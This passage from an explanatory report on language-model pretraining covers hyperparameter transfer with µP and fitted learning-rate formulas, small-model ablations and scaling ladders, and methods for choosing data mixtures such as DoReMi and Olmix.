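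Depth needs its own rule because each layer of a Transformer adds its output to a running total, so a network with twice as many layers makes twice as many additions. Later researchers scaled down each layer's contribution in proportion to the number of layers, so each layer in a network four times as deep adds a quarter as much.

Run length is harder to handle. The proofs behind µP assume a fixed number of training steps as width grows, but developers usually increase the data along with the model. Widening a network from 256 to 8,192 multiplies its weights by about 1,000. If developers keep the same number of training tokens per weight and the same batch size, the run also takes about 1,000 times as many steps.

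A longer run usually needs a lower learning rate. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (Zhou, Xing and colleagues, 2026) found the best rate for models of four sizes, between 550 million and 3 billion weights, and fitted it as proportional to N^(−0.22) × D^(−0.35), where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. By that formula, a model ten times as large needs a rate about 40% lower, and ten times as much data lowers it by about 55%. Scaling up both cuts the rate to roughly a quarter. An engineer who tuned a small model on a short run and corrected only for width would miss the effect of the extra data, which is the larger of the two.

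Settings that prevent overfitting don't transfer well either, because their best values depend on the amount of data as well as the model's size. One of them is weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Developers now use it mainly to keep training stable, and it interacts with the learning rate in ways that µP doesn't cover.

### One layer accounts for most of the benefit

Even for width, µP works for somewhat different reasons than its derivation suggests. The derivation assumes that each weight change lines up fully with the inputs it acts on, so that all n terms add up in the same direction. Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, point out that in real training this alignment is low early on and never becomes complete. They investigate why the best learning rate transfers anyway.

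With AdamW, the standard version of Adam with weight decay, µP differs from the usual setup in four ways: the embedding's learning rate, the starting size of the output weights, the learning rate of the normalization layers and the scaling of attention. Kalra and Barkeshli trained models with all 16 combinations of these changes, at widths from 128 to 2,048. They compared the loss that very wide networks would reach, how closely a simple formula fitted the results, and whether an error in the chosen learning rate would raise the loss more or less as the network grew.

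Correcting only the embedding's learning rate made the usual setup match µP on all three measures. Slowing the embedding's learning in a µP network brought back the usual setup's problems. An embedding that learned too slowly also made training unstable, which is odd, since one would normally expect a slow layer only to delay training. If the result holds for larger models, an engineer could get most of µP's benefit by changing only the embedding's learning rate.

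Kalra and Barkeshli tested models only up to about a billion weights, using a single dataset, optimizer and depth, with one random seed for each setting. In longer runs, where they increased the data in step with the model and added weight decay, µP lost much of its tolerance for small errors in the learning rate.

### When a fitted curve beats the theory

Zhou and colleagues compared the two approaches directly. In one, they used their fitted formula to set a single learning rate for the whole network. In the other, they tuned a µP proxy with 2 billion weights and applied the best available rules for width, depth, weight decay and run length. They then trained mixture-of-experts models, like Reflection's Beam, with 4 billion and 12 billion weights on 500 billion tokens.

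The fitted formula did better than µTransfer at both sizes. After a final phase of training on higher-quality text, the 4-billion-weight model scored 43.5% with the fitted rate and 42.2% with µTransfer on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. On a Chinese counterpart, it scored 42.8% with the fitted rate and 40.6% with µTransfer.

Zhou and colleagues also searched for a separate best learning rate for the embedding, hidden, output and routing weights, and gained almost nothing over a single rate. This seems at odds with Kalra and Barkeshli's result about the embedding. The architecture may explain part of the difference. Zhou and colleagues used QK-Norm, a newer component that rescales the vectors an attention layer compares, and with it engineers had already removed one of the problems µP was meant to fix. Yang and colleagues had described attention scores blowing up with width,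 but in Zhou and colleagues' networks this happened only when the scores were calculated without QK-Norm.

The result is weaker evidence against theory than it first appears. The version of µTransfer that lost was one particular bundle of rules, several of which came from other papers and had nothing to do with width. The fitted formula extrapolates from small models and covers only one architecture and one learning-rate schedule. Zhou and colleagues did not test how large a model either method would work for, and their largest model is about a fortieth the size of Beam. But their comparison does show that a well-explained rule can perform worse than a fitted curve that has no explanation.

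Changing the optimizer causes similar trouble. Apte (2026), in *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better*, notes that since 2025 developers have increasingly replaced AdamW with Muon, which updates a whole matrix of weights at once and limits how much the update can change the layer's output. The 1/n rule depends on Adam moving every weight by about η, so it doesn't carry over to Muon. With the scaling that engineers commonly use for Muon, the shift in a hidden unit grows at most as √n. By the same reasoning as before, widening from 256 to 8,192 would call for a learning rate about 6 times lower instead of 32 times lower.

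Apte also used theory to improve a training recipe. He reasoned that constant weight decay keeps pulling the weights away from the best solution, so he reduced it in step with the learning rate towards the end of training. With this change, a model with 932 million weights reached the same loss in 264,000 steps instead of 374,000. The baseline used identical hyperparameters, though, so tuning the two separately might have narrowed the gap.

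### Which developers use these rules

Meta is the clearest case among frontier developers. According to *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), a set of notes on the Llama 4 models, Meta reported a hyperparameter-transfer method called MetaP. The name suggests a variant of µP, but it doesn't show how Meta handles depth or run length, where µP is weakest.

Microsoft's *µTransfer* says that OpenAI researchers worked on the original experiments, but that doesn't establish that OpenAI trains its released models this way. Aleph Alpha's *In awe at the scale of these tensors* says that the German company added a version of µP to its main code for large-scale training. It developed this version with the chipmaker Graphcore, partly so that most of the arithmetic could run on low-precision 8-bit numbers.

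### What the small model can't predict

µP helps to make progress smoother by preventing avoidable failures. Under the usual setup, a wider network can end up with a higher loss than a narrower one if engineers leave the learning rate unchanged. A developer who saw that in a large run might conclude that scaling had stopped working, when the real fault was a badly chosen number. Yang and colleagues trained µP networks at widths from 256 to 32,768 with a single set of hyperparameters. The wider networks matched or beat the narrower ones almost throughout training.

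A small proxy model can predict the large model's best learning rate, but not all of its skills. If the proxy could do everything the large model can, there would be no reason to train the large model. µTransfer is useful only because the best learning rate stops changing at a small width, while the network's behaviour keeps changing at much larger ones. Yang and colleagues called the best learning rate a "coarse" property and the learned function a "fine" one. They had no theoretical explanation for why the first settles at a much smaller width than the second.

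Theorists have since found other quantities that carry over. In *σTransfer*, Bergna, Ruiz Mazo and colleagues (2026) extended the method to a setting that controls how uncertain a network's predictions are. They transferred this setting from a public model with 1 billion weights to one with 7 billion, with almost no loss of accuracy. They also proved that, under certain conditions, two wide enough networks will agree on which new examples to label or when to decline to answer. But the proofs assume networks so wide that making them wider changes little, whereas developers build larger models to get behaviour that smaller ones don't have.

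The GPT-3 experiment shows that engineers can learn little about a model's individual skills from finding a better learning rate. The µTransfer model had a lower loss than the rerun with the original hyperparameters. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, it scored higher than the rerun when given no worked examples (73.5% against 70.8%) but lower when given several (74.7% against 77.1%). Engineers could not have predicted from the µP rules that one score would rise and the other fall.

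## Testing changes on small models before the large run

Engineers can use µP or a fitted curve to set a large network's learning rate from experiments on small ones. They also have to decide whether to adopt changes such as a new activation function, a different arrangement of layers or a cleaner dataset. To test a change, they train small models with and without it and compare the results, in an experiment called an ablation. The main difficulty is predicting from the small models how the change will affect the large one.

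### One ablation, step by step

König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, define what an ablation is meant to measure. Call the existing recipe ψ, the change a, and the outcome y, such as the loss at the end of training. The effect of the change is

τ = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ]

Here y(a) is the outcome with the change, y(∅) is the outcome without it, and E is the average over random variation such as the seed. If y is the loss, a negative τ means the change helped. Because ψ appears in both terms, the effect is specific to one recipe, and the same change may do nothing for another.

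Suppose an engineer wants to test a new activation function, the simple curve that each hidden unit applies to its input. She trains the baseline, then a second model that differs only in that function, using the same training text, validation text and program that cuts text into tokens.

Next she has to tune both versions with equal effort. If the new function works best at half the old learning rate and she trains both versions at the old one, she will blame the function for a badly set learning rate. Tuning takes a lot of compute. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection's team reduced it by combining the learning rate and weight decay into one quantity, roughly how far each step turns the weights relative to their size. They trained a model at each of six values, from half the starting value to 1.4 times it, fitted a parabola to the losses and picked the lowest point.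 Searching six values of each setting separately, in every combination, would have taken 36 runs.

*ArchSpace*, a public platform for testing new architectures, offers contributors several levels of tuning. The level that needs the least compute reuses the baseline's best settings and trains one model per compute budget, which suits a design close to the baseline. The most thorough level tries four to six model sizes at each budget and tunes each size with a grid of, for example, 16 combinations of learning rate and batch size.

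The engineer then repeats both runs with several seeds and compares the average losses. Averaging four seeds halves the random variation. She should compare only finished runs. In one *ArchSpace* sweep, models with lower learning rates were ahead during the main phase of training, but a model with a higher rate finished with the lowest loss after the schedule cut the rates at the end.

A developer who tests many changes will still adopt some useless ones by luck. If one useless change in twenty passes the test by chance, a hundred useless proposals will produce about five adoptions. Testing each change at several model sizes removes most of these, because a useless change rarely passes by chance at every size.

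### What a lower loss is worth in compute

An engineer can't tell whether a change is worth adopting just by seeing loss fall from 2.50 to 2.49. Developers therefore convert the improvement into a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a better recipe cuts the compute needed to reach the same performance. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, define the gain as a function of scale, f(C). If the old recipe reaches some level of performance with compute C, the new recipe reaches it with C/f(C). The new recipe therefore needs half the compute when f(C) is 2, and more compute than the old one when f(C) is below 1.

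Reflection estimates the gain from the scaling law, L(C) = aC^b + c. The team trains the baseline at several sizes and fits the curve. It then trains the changed model with compute C, records its loss L, and uses the curve to work out how much compute the baseline would have needed to reach that loss:

gain = (1/C) × ((L − c)/a)^(1/b)

Suppose b is −0.1, the floor c is 1.5, and the baseline reaches a loss of 2.50, so its reducible loss is 1.00. With the same compute, the changed model reaches 2.49, a reducible loss of 0.99. The baseline would have needed 0.99^(−10), or about 1.11, times the compute to match it. Reflection treats a 5% gain as the smallest it can reliably detect. On the same curve, a gain of that size lowers the loss by only 0.005, so engineers need careful tuning and repeated runs to detect it.

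The measured gain also depends on whether a team counts arithmetic operations or training time. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a report on a model with about 35 billion active weights, compares two ways of arranging expert blocks. Microsoft AI's design alternates layers of experts with ordinary layers. The other design has experts in every layer, including one expert that all tokens share. It had a gain of 1.03 when the team counted operations but only 0.82 when it counted training time. A team that looked only at operations could have chosen the design that took longer to train.

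### A change that loses at small scale and wins at large scale

The gain from a change can rise or fall with the size of the run, and then one small test can give the wrong answer. Take an invented change whose gain is

f(C) = 0.7 × (C/C₀)^0.1

where C₀ is the compute of the smallest test.

| Compute for the baseline | f(C) | Compute the changed recipe needs to match it |
|---|---|---|
| C₀ | 0.70 | 1.43 C₀ |
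| 10 C₀ | 0.88 | 11.3 C₀ |
| 100 C₀ | 1.11 | 90 C₀ |
| 1,000 C₀ | 1.40 | 716 C₀ |

At C₀, the changed recipe needs 43% more compute than the baseline, so an engineer who ran only that test would reject it. The two need equal compute at about 35 times C₀. The changed recipe needs modestly less than the baseline at 100 times C₀ and over a quarter less at 1,000 times.

Engineers can catch a change like this with a scaling ladder, a series of models of increasing size on which they repeat the same ablation. At C₀, 10 C₀ and 100 C₀, the engineer would see gains of 0.70, 0.88 and 1.11. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 1.26, so she could extend the trend to the size she wants.

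The extrapolation can go badly wrong if the ladder is short. Suppose she has only the first two rungs, and each measured gain is off by 5%. If the first is too high and the second too low, she will forecast a gain of 1.09 at 1,000 C₀, and the change will look barely worth having. With the errors reversed, she will forecast 1.78, which would look like a breakthrough.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) points out that the definition of a gain is also ambiguous when the gain varies with scale. One can fix the old recipe's compute and calculate how much the new recipe saves, or fix the new recipe's compute and calculate how much more the old one would need. In the invented example, at 1,000 C₀, the first method gives 1.40 and the second gives 1.45. The gap widens as the gain depends more steeply on scale.

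The benefit of a change can shrink or grow with scale. Microsoft AI warns that the apparent benefits of new designs and datasets often shrink as compute grows. In contrast, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that a better split of compute between model size and data was worth a factor of 1.75 for a model the size of GPT-2 and 4 for one the size of Google's much larger PaLM. A developer who tests only small models will tend to adopt changes whose benefits shrink with scale and miss those whose benefits grow. The missed gains could then arrive all at once when someone tests the change on a larger model.

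### Reflection's ladder

In each ablation on Reflection's ladder for Beam, every rung had the same ratio of width to depth and the same number of training tokens per active weight. This rule applied to changes in data, arithmetic precision, and architecture. The team accepted a change if it reliably saved compute across the rungs without making training unstable or lowering scores on later evaluations.

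Because the number of training tokens rises with the number of weights, a model a tenth the size of the target takes about a hundredth as much compute to train. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024), researchers trained 16 models with up to 1.3 billion weights to predict the performance of two larger ones. Training all 16 took 3.2% as much compute as the 7-billion-weight target and 1.3% as much as the 13-billion-weight one.

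Small rungs can also hide the effects of repeating data. Beam went through its code an average of 2.3 times, because Reflection repeated valuable data to fill out the run. A rung with a hundredth of the tokens would need only about 84 billion of the 3.6 trillion tokens of code available, so it would hardly ever repeat a document. An engineer using that rung to compare a small, strictly filtered code collection with a larger, looser one would therefore underestimate the drawback of strict filtering, which is that the final model trains on the same documents repeatedly. Reflection addressed this by shrinking the collection too, which it calls data-limited subsampling. A rung with a hundredth of the tokens gets a hundredth of the code, and so also goes through its code 2.3 times.

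Testing changes one at a time can exaggerate their combined effect, since two changes may solve the same problem, as µP's attention scaling and QK-Norm do. Gundlach and colleagues tested a series of improvements separately, starting from an older type of language model, and the individual gains multiplied to 21.7×. The improvements combined gave a gain of 7.9×. Reflection periodically tested several changes together on a larger model, which let the team catch such overlaps early.

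Reflection describes how closely Beam matched its forecast but gives no percentage error. The extrapolation also covered far less than four orders of magnitude in compute. Going from 300 million to 23.4 billion active weights multiplies compute by about 6,000, but the ladder reached 6 billion, so the last step multiplied compute by only about 15.

*ArchSpace* reports a similar test. The researchers fitted scaling laws on runs of up to 10^20 operations, froze them, and then trained four larger models with up to about ten times that compute. Every prediction was within 0.5% of the measured loss. That is accurate, but on the invented curve used above, 0.5% of a loss of 2.5 corresponds to about 13% of the compute, more than twice the smallest gain Reflection looks for. Comparing the forecasts for two recipes is safer than trusting either one alone, because errors that affect both mostly cancel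 out.

The predictions were less accurate when the ratio of tokens to weights changed. On the *ArchSpace* ladder, runs with about a billion weights had 10 to 14 tokens per weight. The researchers then trained a model of that size with about 130 tokens per weight. The frozen law overestimated the loss in all 11 runs, by about 1% on average, and the best learning rate was 3.6 times the predicted one at the same batch size. Microsoft AI similarly tested most architecture changes at 100 to 200 tokens per weight, but its final run had roughly 865.

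### How small can the test models be?

Reflection's team found little signal in models with fewer than 500 million active weights. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue that much smaller models can be useful and that researchers have blamed size for problems caused by poor tuning.

They trained models with between 4 million and 268 million weights, fitted scaling laws to the smallest and tested the fits on the largest. The results depended mainly on how many combinations of hyperparameters they tried at each size. With 4 or 16 combinations, no usable law appeared. With 64, the law was clear, but its predictions for larger models were poor. With 256, the predictions were accurate.

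Small models are hard to tune because good settings are rare. At 4 million weights, 7.9% of randomly chosen combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million weights. Four random tries would therefore miss that range about 72% of the time with the smaller model and 27% of the time with the larger one. Some models would be much worse than others for reasons unrelated to size, so a curve of loss against size would be mostly noise.

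Thorough tuning is practical at these sizes. If parameters and data grow together, one run with a billion weights takes as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million weights or 65,536 runs at 4 million. Lourie and colleagues recommend searching widely on small models and then making small adjustments while scaling up, since imperfect settings hurt large models less.

Some of Reflection's trouble with small models may come from too little tuning, since a sweep of six values tunes far less thoroughly than 256 random combinations. Reflection also tested changes to the data on its ladder, and Lourie and colleagues expect such changes to need different methods.

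Lourie and colleagues tried their approach on an old question about the Transformer, whether normalization should come before or after each layer's main computation. The original design put it after ("post-norm"), and researchers took almost three years to agree that putting it before ("pre-norm") was better. Lourie and colleagues compared the two at 4 million, 34 million and 134 million weights, using 128 to 512 combinations of hyperparameters for each design and size. This took about as much compute as five training runs of a billion-weight model. Post-norm was harder to tune at all three sizes, and pre-norm scaled better across them.

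Beyond those sizes, the winner depended on what was assumed about the floor in the scaling law. With a separate floor for each design, the fitted curves eventually crossed and post-norm won, but with a shared floor, pre-norm stayed ahead. Estimates of the floor are very unreliable, because small models never get close to it. When Lourie and colleagues fitted the same type of law to independent samples of runs, the curves agreed near the data but diverged widely beyond it. They therefore advise against choosing a design by its extrapolated loss alone. Their test was also easier than settling an open question, because they already knew the accepted answer.

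### Does a lower loss mean a more capable model?

Engineers want a capable model, but they judge ablations by loss because it is smooth and takes little compute to measure. Lourie and colleagues rely on a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models pretrained on the same data have the same capabilities if they have the same loss, even if their size, architecture or hyperparameters differ. If so, a recipe that reaches a given loss with less compute also reaches the matching capabilities with less compute. Lourie and colleagues checked the relationship between loss and capabilities on a few tasks easy enough for small models, and the pre-norm and post-norm models followed the same trend.

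The *ArchSpace* sweep seems mostly consistent with this finding, even though its lowest loss and highest benchmark score came from different recipes that used the same data. Those two recipes were almost tied, with a loss of 2.4878 and a score of 27.9 for one, and a loss of 2.4941 and a score of 28.0 for the other. The results include only one run per setting, so the 0.1-point difference in score could easily be luck. Across all 11 runs, lower loss went with higher scores, with a correlation of about −0.83, and the researchers chose the recipe with the lowest loss.

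The benchmark was also a weak test for a model of this size. The model scored 3.2% on mathematics and 27% to 29% on the two groups of multiple-choice questions, where guessing among four options would give 25%. Much of the variation in the overall score may therefore have been noise.

The disagreement over how sensitive large models are to their hyperparameters comes mostly from different standards for how close to the best loss a setting must be to count as good. Lourie and colleagues counted a combination as good if its loss was within 0.1 bits per character of the best. If a token averages four characters, and if *ArchSpace* measures loss per token with natural logarithms, as is usual, that margin is more than ten times the gap between the best and worst of the 11 runs. By that standard, all 11 had good settings. An engineer who wants to save 5% of compute needs a much stricter standard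 and so still has to tune a large model.

The two sets of experiments are therefore compatible. With fixed data, loss is a good guide to which recipe is better, except when the recipes are nearly tied.

The link can break when the data change, as the next stage of *ArchSpace* shows. The researchers continued training the selected model on 10 billion tokens of different, longer texts, about 7% of the number used in pretraining. Its benchmark score rose from 27.9 to 46.3, and its score on school science questions rose from about 27% to 67%. Some scores fell, including that on LAMBADA, the last-word test. The researchers allowed longer inputs in the second evaluation, which may account for part of the change.

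Individual skills are also hard to forecast. Lourie and colleagues cite their earlier work, in which as few as 39% of tasks improved predictably with scale.

### What only a larger run can check

König and colleagues group the ways an experiment can mislead under four types of validity, and a test on small models does well on two of them.

| Type of validity | Question | Small-model ablations |
|---|---|---|
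| Statistical | Is the difference more than noise? | Usually sound, if there are enough runs |
| Internal | Did the change cause the difference? | Sound, because only the change differs |
| External | Does the result hold for the large recipe? | The main threat |
| Construct | Does the measurement capture what researchers care about? | At risk when loss stands in for skill |

Developers can reduce the first problem with more seeds, but no number of small runs can establish that a result holds at a larger scale. König and colleagues say that developers have to train larger models to check this. They consider a scaling law a claim that small results carry over, and say that this claim needs its own evidence.

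The evidence that small models can predict the results of large runs is strongest for pretraining loss. König and colleagues cite DeepSeek, which accurately predicted the performance of a model with 67 billion weights from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. Predictions fail more often when the training recipe changes along with the size. Several groups have found that a scaling law for model size and data holds only while the composition of the pretraining data stays the same.

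Some abilities, which researchers call emergent, appear only above a certain scale. If a skill is absent below 10 billion weights, tests on models of up to 6 billion weights will not reveal it, however well engineers tune the models. Testing larger models helps but quickly becomes expensive. With a fixed number of tokens per weight, training a model half the size of the target takes a quarter as much compute as training the target, and a skill could still appear between the two sizes.

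## Choosing the data mixture

Changing the data mixture changes the loss that gradient descent minimizes, whereas a better architecture or learning rate helps it lower a given loss with less compute. The mixture is therefore developers' most direct way, during pretraining, to choose which skills the model should develop.

Suppose the training text comes from n domains, such as web pages, code and mathematics, and domain i supplies a share kᵢ of the tokens. The shares add up to 1. Gradient descent then works on a weighted sum:

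L(θ) = k₁L₁(θ) + k₂L₂(θ) + … + kₙLₙ(θ)

Here Lᵢ is the average loss on domain i. The gradient of the total loss is the sum of the domain gradients with the same weights, so each update is a compromise between the directions that would reduce the loss on each domain.

A network with one weight shows the effect. Let the loss on web text be (θ − 2)²/2 and the loss on code be (θ − 10)²/2, so the best weight is 2 for web text and 10 for code. At θ = 5, the slope is 3 for web text and −5 for code. With equal shares the combined slope is −1, so training raises the weight until it settles at 6. With 80% web text the combined slope is 1.4, so training lowers the weight until it settles at 3.6. Any learning rate that converges gives the same two endpoints. In a network with billions of weights the domains conflict less, because different weights can serve different domains and a pattern learned from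 one can help with another. Developers have to measure how much conflict remains.

They can't pick the shares by training loss, which favours predictable text, so they need a separate score. A survey by Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, writes the problem as one search inside another. Gradient descent finds the weights θ(k) for a given set of shares k, and the outer search looks for the shares whose trained model does best on a chosen evaluation:

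k* = the k that minimizes L_val(θ(k))

An exact solution would take a full pretraining run for every candidate mixture, so all practical methods approximate it. People also choose the evaluation, and that choice largely determines which skills the search favours.

### Hand-set shares, DoReMi and swarms

The cheapest methods are rules. A developer can give every domain the same share, or give each domain a share proportional to the amount of text available. A setting called the temperature, T, moves between these two extremes:

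kᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / (p₁^(1/T) + … + pₙ^(1/T))

where pᵢ is domain i's share of the available text. At T = 1 the shares stay proportional, and as T rises they approach equality. If one domain holds 90% of the text and another 10%, a temperature of 2 changes the shares to 75% and 25%. Rules like this take no extra training, and many teams still start from them, although the survey reports that mixtures found by training small models usually do better.

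DoReMi, published in 2023 by Xie and colleagues, was an early method of that kind. The researchers train a small reference model on a default mixture. They then train a second small model while an algorithm repeatedly increases the share of the domains where the second model's loss is furthest above the reference model's. The average shares over that run become the mixture for the large model. In the original work, the second small model had 280 million weights and the large model had 8 billion. DoReMi uses no information about the tasks the final model will face. It aims to avoid doing badly on any domain rather than improve a particular skill.

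In swarm methods, researchers train many small models, each on a different mixture, and score them on a set of tasks. They fit a regression that predicts the scores from the mixture, then solve for the mixture with the best predicted score. Each model keeps one mixture throughout training and supplies one data point, whereas the proxy model in DoReMi tries different mixtures during a single run.

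### Olmix

*Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026) describes the swarm method used for Olmo 3, a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI. The paper identifies two problems with earlier methods. First, nobody had established how to configure them. Published methods used proxies of 1 million to 400 million weights and swarms of about 20 to more than 500 runs, usually without justification. Second, earlier methods assumed a fixed list of datasets, while real teams keep adding, removing, splitting and revising datasets until the large run begins.

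To study the configuration problem, the team divided a large web corpus into 24 topics and trained target models with a billion weights on 100 billion tokens. They scored each model on 52 tasks covering mathematics, code and common-sense questions. The score, bits per byte, measures how improbable the correct answer is under the model, adjusted for the answer's length, so lower is better. It changes smoothly even in models too small to answer correctly.

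They found that proxies with 1 million weights were unreliable. The ranking of mixtures by these proxies had a correlation of only 0.73 with the ranking by billion-weight models, against about 0.9 for proxies with 15 million weights or more. They settled on 30 million weights and 3 billion tokens. For each task, they fitted

score = c + exp(a₁k₁ + a₂k₂ + … + aₙkₙ)

The constant c is a floor, and each domain has its own a. A negative a means that more text from that domain improves the score on that task, with diminishing returns. With n domains, the formula has n + 1 unknowns, so a fit needs at least n + 1 runs, and the team recommends three times as many. For 24 topics, that is 75 runs. Together they take about 7% of the compute of a single target run with a billion weights, if compute is proportional to weights times tokens.

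The mixture with the best predicted score was not the best in practice. The predictions come from noisy fits to tiny models, so optimizing them exactly favors mixtures that the errors make look better than they are. The team got better billion-weight models by adding a penalty for moving too far from the natural shares, which are proportional to the amount of text available.

The team also had to limit repetition. If code makes up 5% of the available text and the mixture calls for 40%, the run will go through the code eight times. The team capped each domain's share at rN/R, where N is the number of tokens in the domain, R the number in the whole run and r the largest acceptable number of passes. As the team relaxed the cap from two passes to no limit, the share of web pages about software development kept growing and the share of literature shrank. Under a tight cap, literature partly filled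 space left by a shortage of more useful text. The mixture therefore depends on both the available text and the skills the developers want.

For the second problem, changing datasets, the team reused old mixtures instead of starting again. When a new dataset arrives, they freeze the ratios among the existing domains, treat those domains as one, and search only for the best split between old and new data. For example, if three domains have shares of 25%, 25% and 50%, and the best split is 40% old data and 60% new, the final shares are 10%, 10%, 20% and 60%. This method can go wrong when old and new datasets affect the same tasks. After the team added a collection of source code, the best share for software development pages changed sharply, so they recalculated that topic's share too.

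They tested the approach on a sequence of five dataset updates that ended with 64 domains.

| Method | Small training runs | Improvement over natural shares |
|---|---|---|
| Recalculate everything, large swarms | 832 | 12.2% |
| Recalculate everything, small swarms | about the same as for reuse | 10.8% |
| Reuse all unaffected ratios | 216 | 11.6% |
| Reuse most, recalculate closely related domains | 272 | 12.0% |

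A model trained on the best mixture needed about 20,000 training steps, instead of 61,000, to match the final score of one trained on the natural shares, a 3.05-fold speedup. That is a large gain for a change that adds no text and keeps the same architecture. But the figure comes from the best of several random seeds. The target models had only a billion weights, and the team says its findings still need checking at larger scales.

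*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on the released models, shows how much the method changed the mixture in a real training run. Code made up about 1.5% of the text the team had collected but 6.9% of the final mixture of 6 trillion tokens, so the run repeated it about three times. Mathematical web pages went from 0.4% to 2.6%, and the run made more than four passes over them. In the team's tests on billion-weight models, reweighting the web topics improved scores on average but slightly lowered them on 13 of 54 tasks.

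### Do small models rank datasets correctly?

Every proxy method assumes that a dataset that suits a small model will also suit a large one. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) tested this in *Small-to-Large Generalization*. They trained models of 40 million to 760 million weights on ten datasets, six from single sources such as Wikipedia and four assembled by automatic selection methods, scaling the number of tokens with the model. They measured each model's loss on six test sets and checked, for each test set, whether the datasets that gave a small model a low loss did the same for the largest one.

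Models with 57 million weights agreed closely with those of 760 million, although they used 175 times less compute. Models with 40 million weights used 370 times less compute, and their agreement stayed high on four test sets but weakened on SQuAD and TriviaQA, two question-answering tests. Some small models answered no better than chance on a task and still had losses that tracked the large model's, so a small model can be a useful proxy even on tasks it can't do.

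The result is encouraging for broad choices, but datasets from single sources differ a great deal, so ranking them is easier than ranking two mixtures that differ by a few percentage points of code. Selecting individual training documents is more demanding and needed larger proxies. When Khaddaj and colleagues used proxies this way, the benefit to the large model began to shrink once the proxy's compute fell to about a quarter of the large model's.

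In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) are less optimistic about standard practice. They point out that data teams usually train every proxy with the same hyperparameters to keep the comparison fair, while the team that trains the large model tunes the settings to the dataset it receives. A dataset that does worse in the proxy comparison can therefore do better in the large run. In one test, the researchers compared a public web dataset with a more strictly deduplicated version. The original was better at one learning rate, and the stricter version was better at a slightly higher one.

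They then ranked 23 datasets. Ten were different mixtures of domains, three were well-known web collections, six varied the quality filtering and four varied the removal of duplicates. The target models had up to a billion weights. The researchers tuned the hyperparameters separately for each dataset, which contributed to the project's total of more than 20,000 training runs. With proxies of 70 million to 125 million weights at standard learning rates, the correlation between the proxy's ranking and the large model's was below 0.75. When they cut the proxy's learning rate to less than 0.0001, the correlation rose above 0.92.

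Their explanation starts from a single training step. If g is the slope of the loss on the training batch, the step changes the loss on the validation text by approximately

−η(g_val · g) + (η²/2)(g · Hg)

The first term measures how well the step suggested by the training data matches the step that would reduce the validation loss. The second depends on H, the curvature of the validation loss, and reduces the improvement where the curvature is positive. Because the second term contains η², it has little effect at a small learning rate but can determine the result at a larger one.

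In an invented example, dataset A has an alignment of 10 and a curvature term, g · Hg, of 100, while dataset B has 8 and 20. At a learning rate of 0.01, a step on A lowers the loss by 0.095 and a step on B by 0.079, so A looks better. At 0.1, the reductions are 0.5 and 0.7, so B looks better. Tuning the large model limits the harm from curvature, so the model's best result depends more on alignment, which is almost all that a proxy with a tiny learning rate measures.

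Wang and colleagues proved that the ranking is preserved for simplified networks in which only the last layer learns, but the evidence for language models is experimental. The remedy also makes the choice of validation text matter even more than usual, because a proxy that barely moves from its starting point mostly measures how similar the training text is to the validation text.

With ordinary learning rates, the Olmix proxies reached a correlation of about 0.9, but this doesn't settle the disagreement. Chen, Murray and colleagues report a single learning rate for their target models, and tuning the rate separately for each mixture might have changed the order. Their candidates were also all mixtures of the same 24 topics, without the differences in filtering and duplication that seem to make the best learning rate vary.

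The best number of times to repeat data does change with model size. Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, trained models on a fixed pool of 100 million valuable tokens mixed with general web text, and varied the number of passes through the pool. On a collection of mathematical text, 16 passes beat 8 for a model with 50 million weights. At 80 million weights 8 passes were better, and at 520 million they were better in all 12 paired comparisons, despite using half as many training tokens. In their model of the loss, the harm from repeating text grows faster with size than the benefit.

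Copying the small model's choice would therefore have been a mistake, but the trend across sizes was still useful. Wang and Kanamori fitted a trend to the loss for each number of passes between 35 million and 80 million weights, and used it to shortlist three of the seven options. On two other text collections, the shortlist contained the best of the seven at both 200 million and 520 million weights. The pool supplied 80% of training tokens in these experiments, far more than any one repeated source in Olmo 3, so the penalty for repetition in a frontier run is probably smaller.

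### Can a mixture place a particular skill?

Code is a good test because developers have long believed that training on it teaches models more than programming. *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?* (2023) found that a model with 2.6 billion weights trained on code beat one with 13 billion trained only on ordinary text on most of the reasoning tasks tested, few of which involved code. *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024) found that more code improved performance on arithmetic and tasks with highly structured answers, but harmed it on tasks that depend on linguistic or real-world knowledge.

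Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, ran the most careful test. They built a corpus of about 10 trillion tokens in seven domains, separating pure code, meaning programs without explanatory text, from pages that mix code with explanation. They then trained models with and without a domain, replacing the removed text with more from the other domains to keep the total number of tokens fixed. In another experiment, they kept the share of mathematics constant but replaced part of it with longer, more structured worked solutions.

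| Change to the mixture | Scores that rose | Scores that fell |
|---|---|---|
| Pure code included | Programming tests; GSM8K (school word problems) by 0.4% | OlympiadBench (competition mathematics) by 47%; MATH (harder problems) by 23%; HellaSwag (common sense) by 2% |
| Mathematics included | Mathematics tests; CodeForces (competitive programming) by 37% | CruxEval (predicting what a program does) by 17%; HellaSwag by 3% |
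| More structured mathematics, same total share | OlympiadBench by 48%; MATH by 23% | GSM8K by 6%; programming tests by about 1% |

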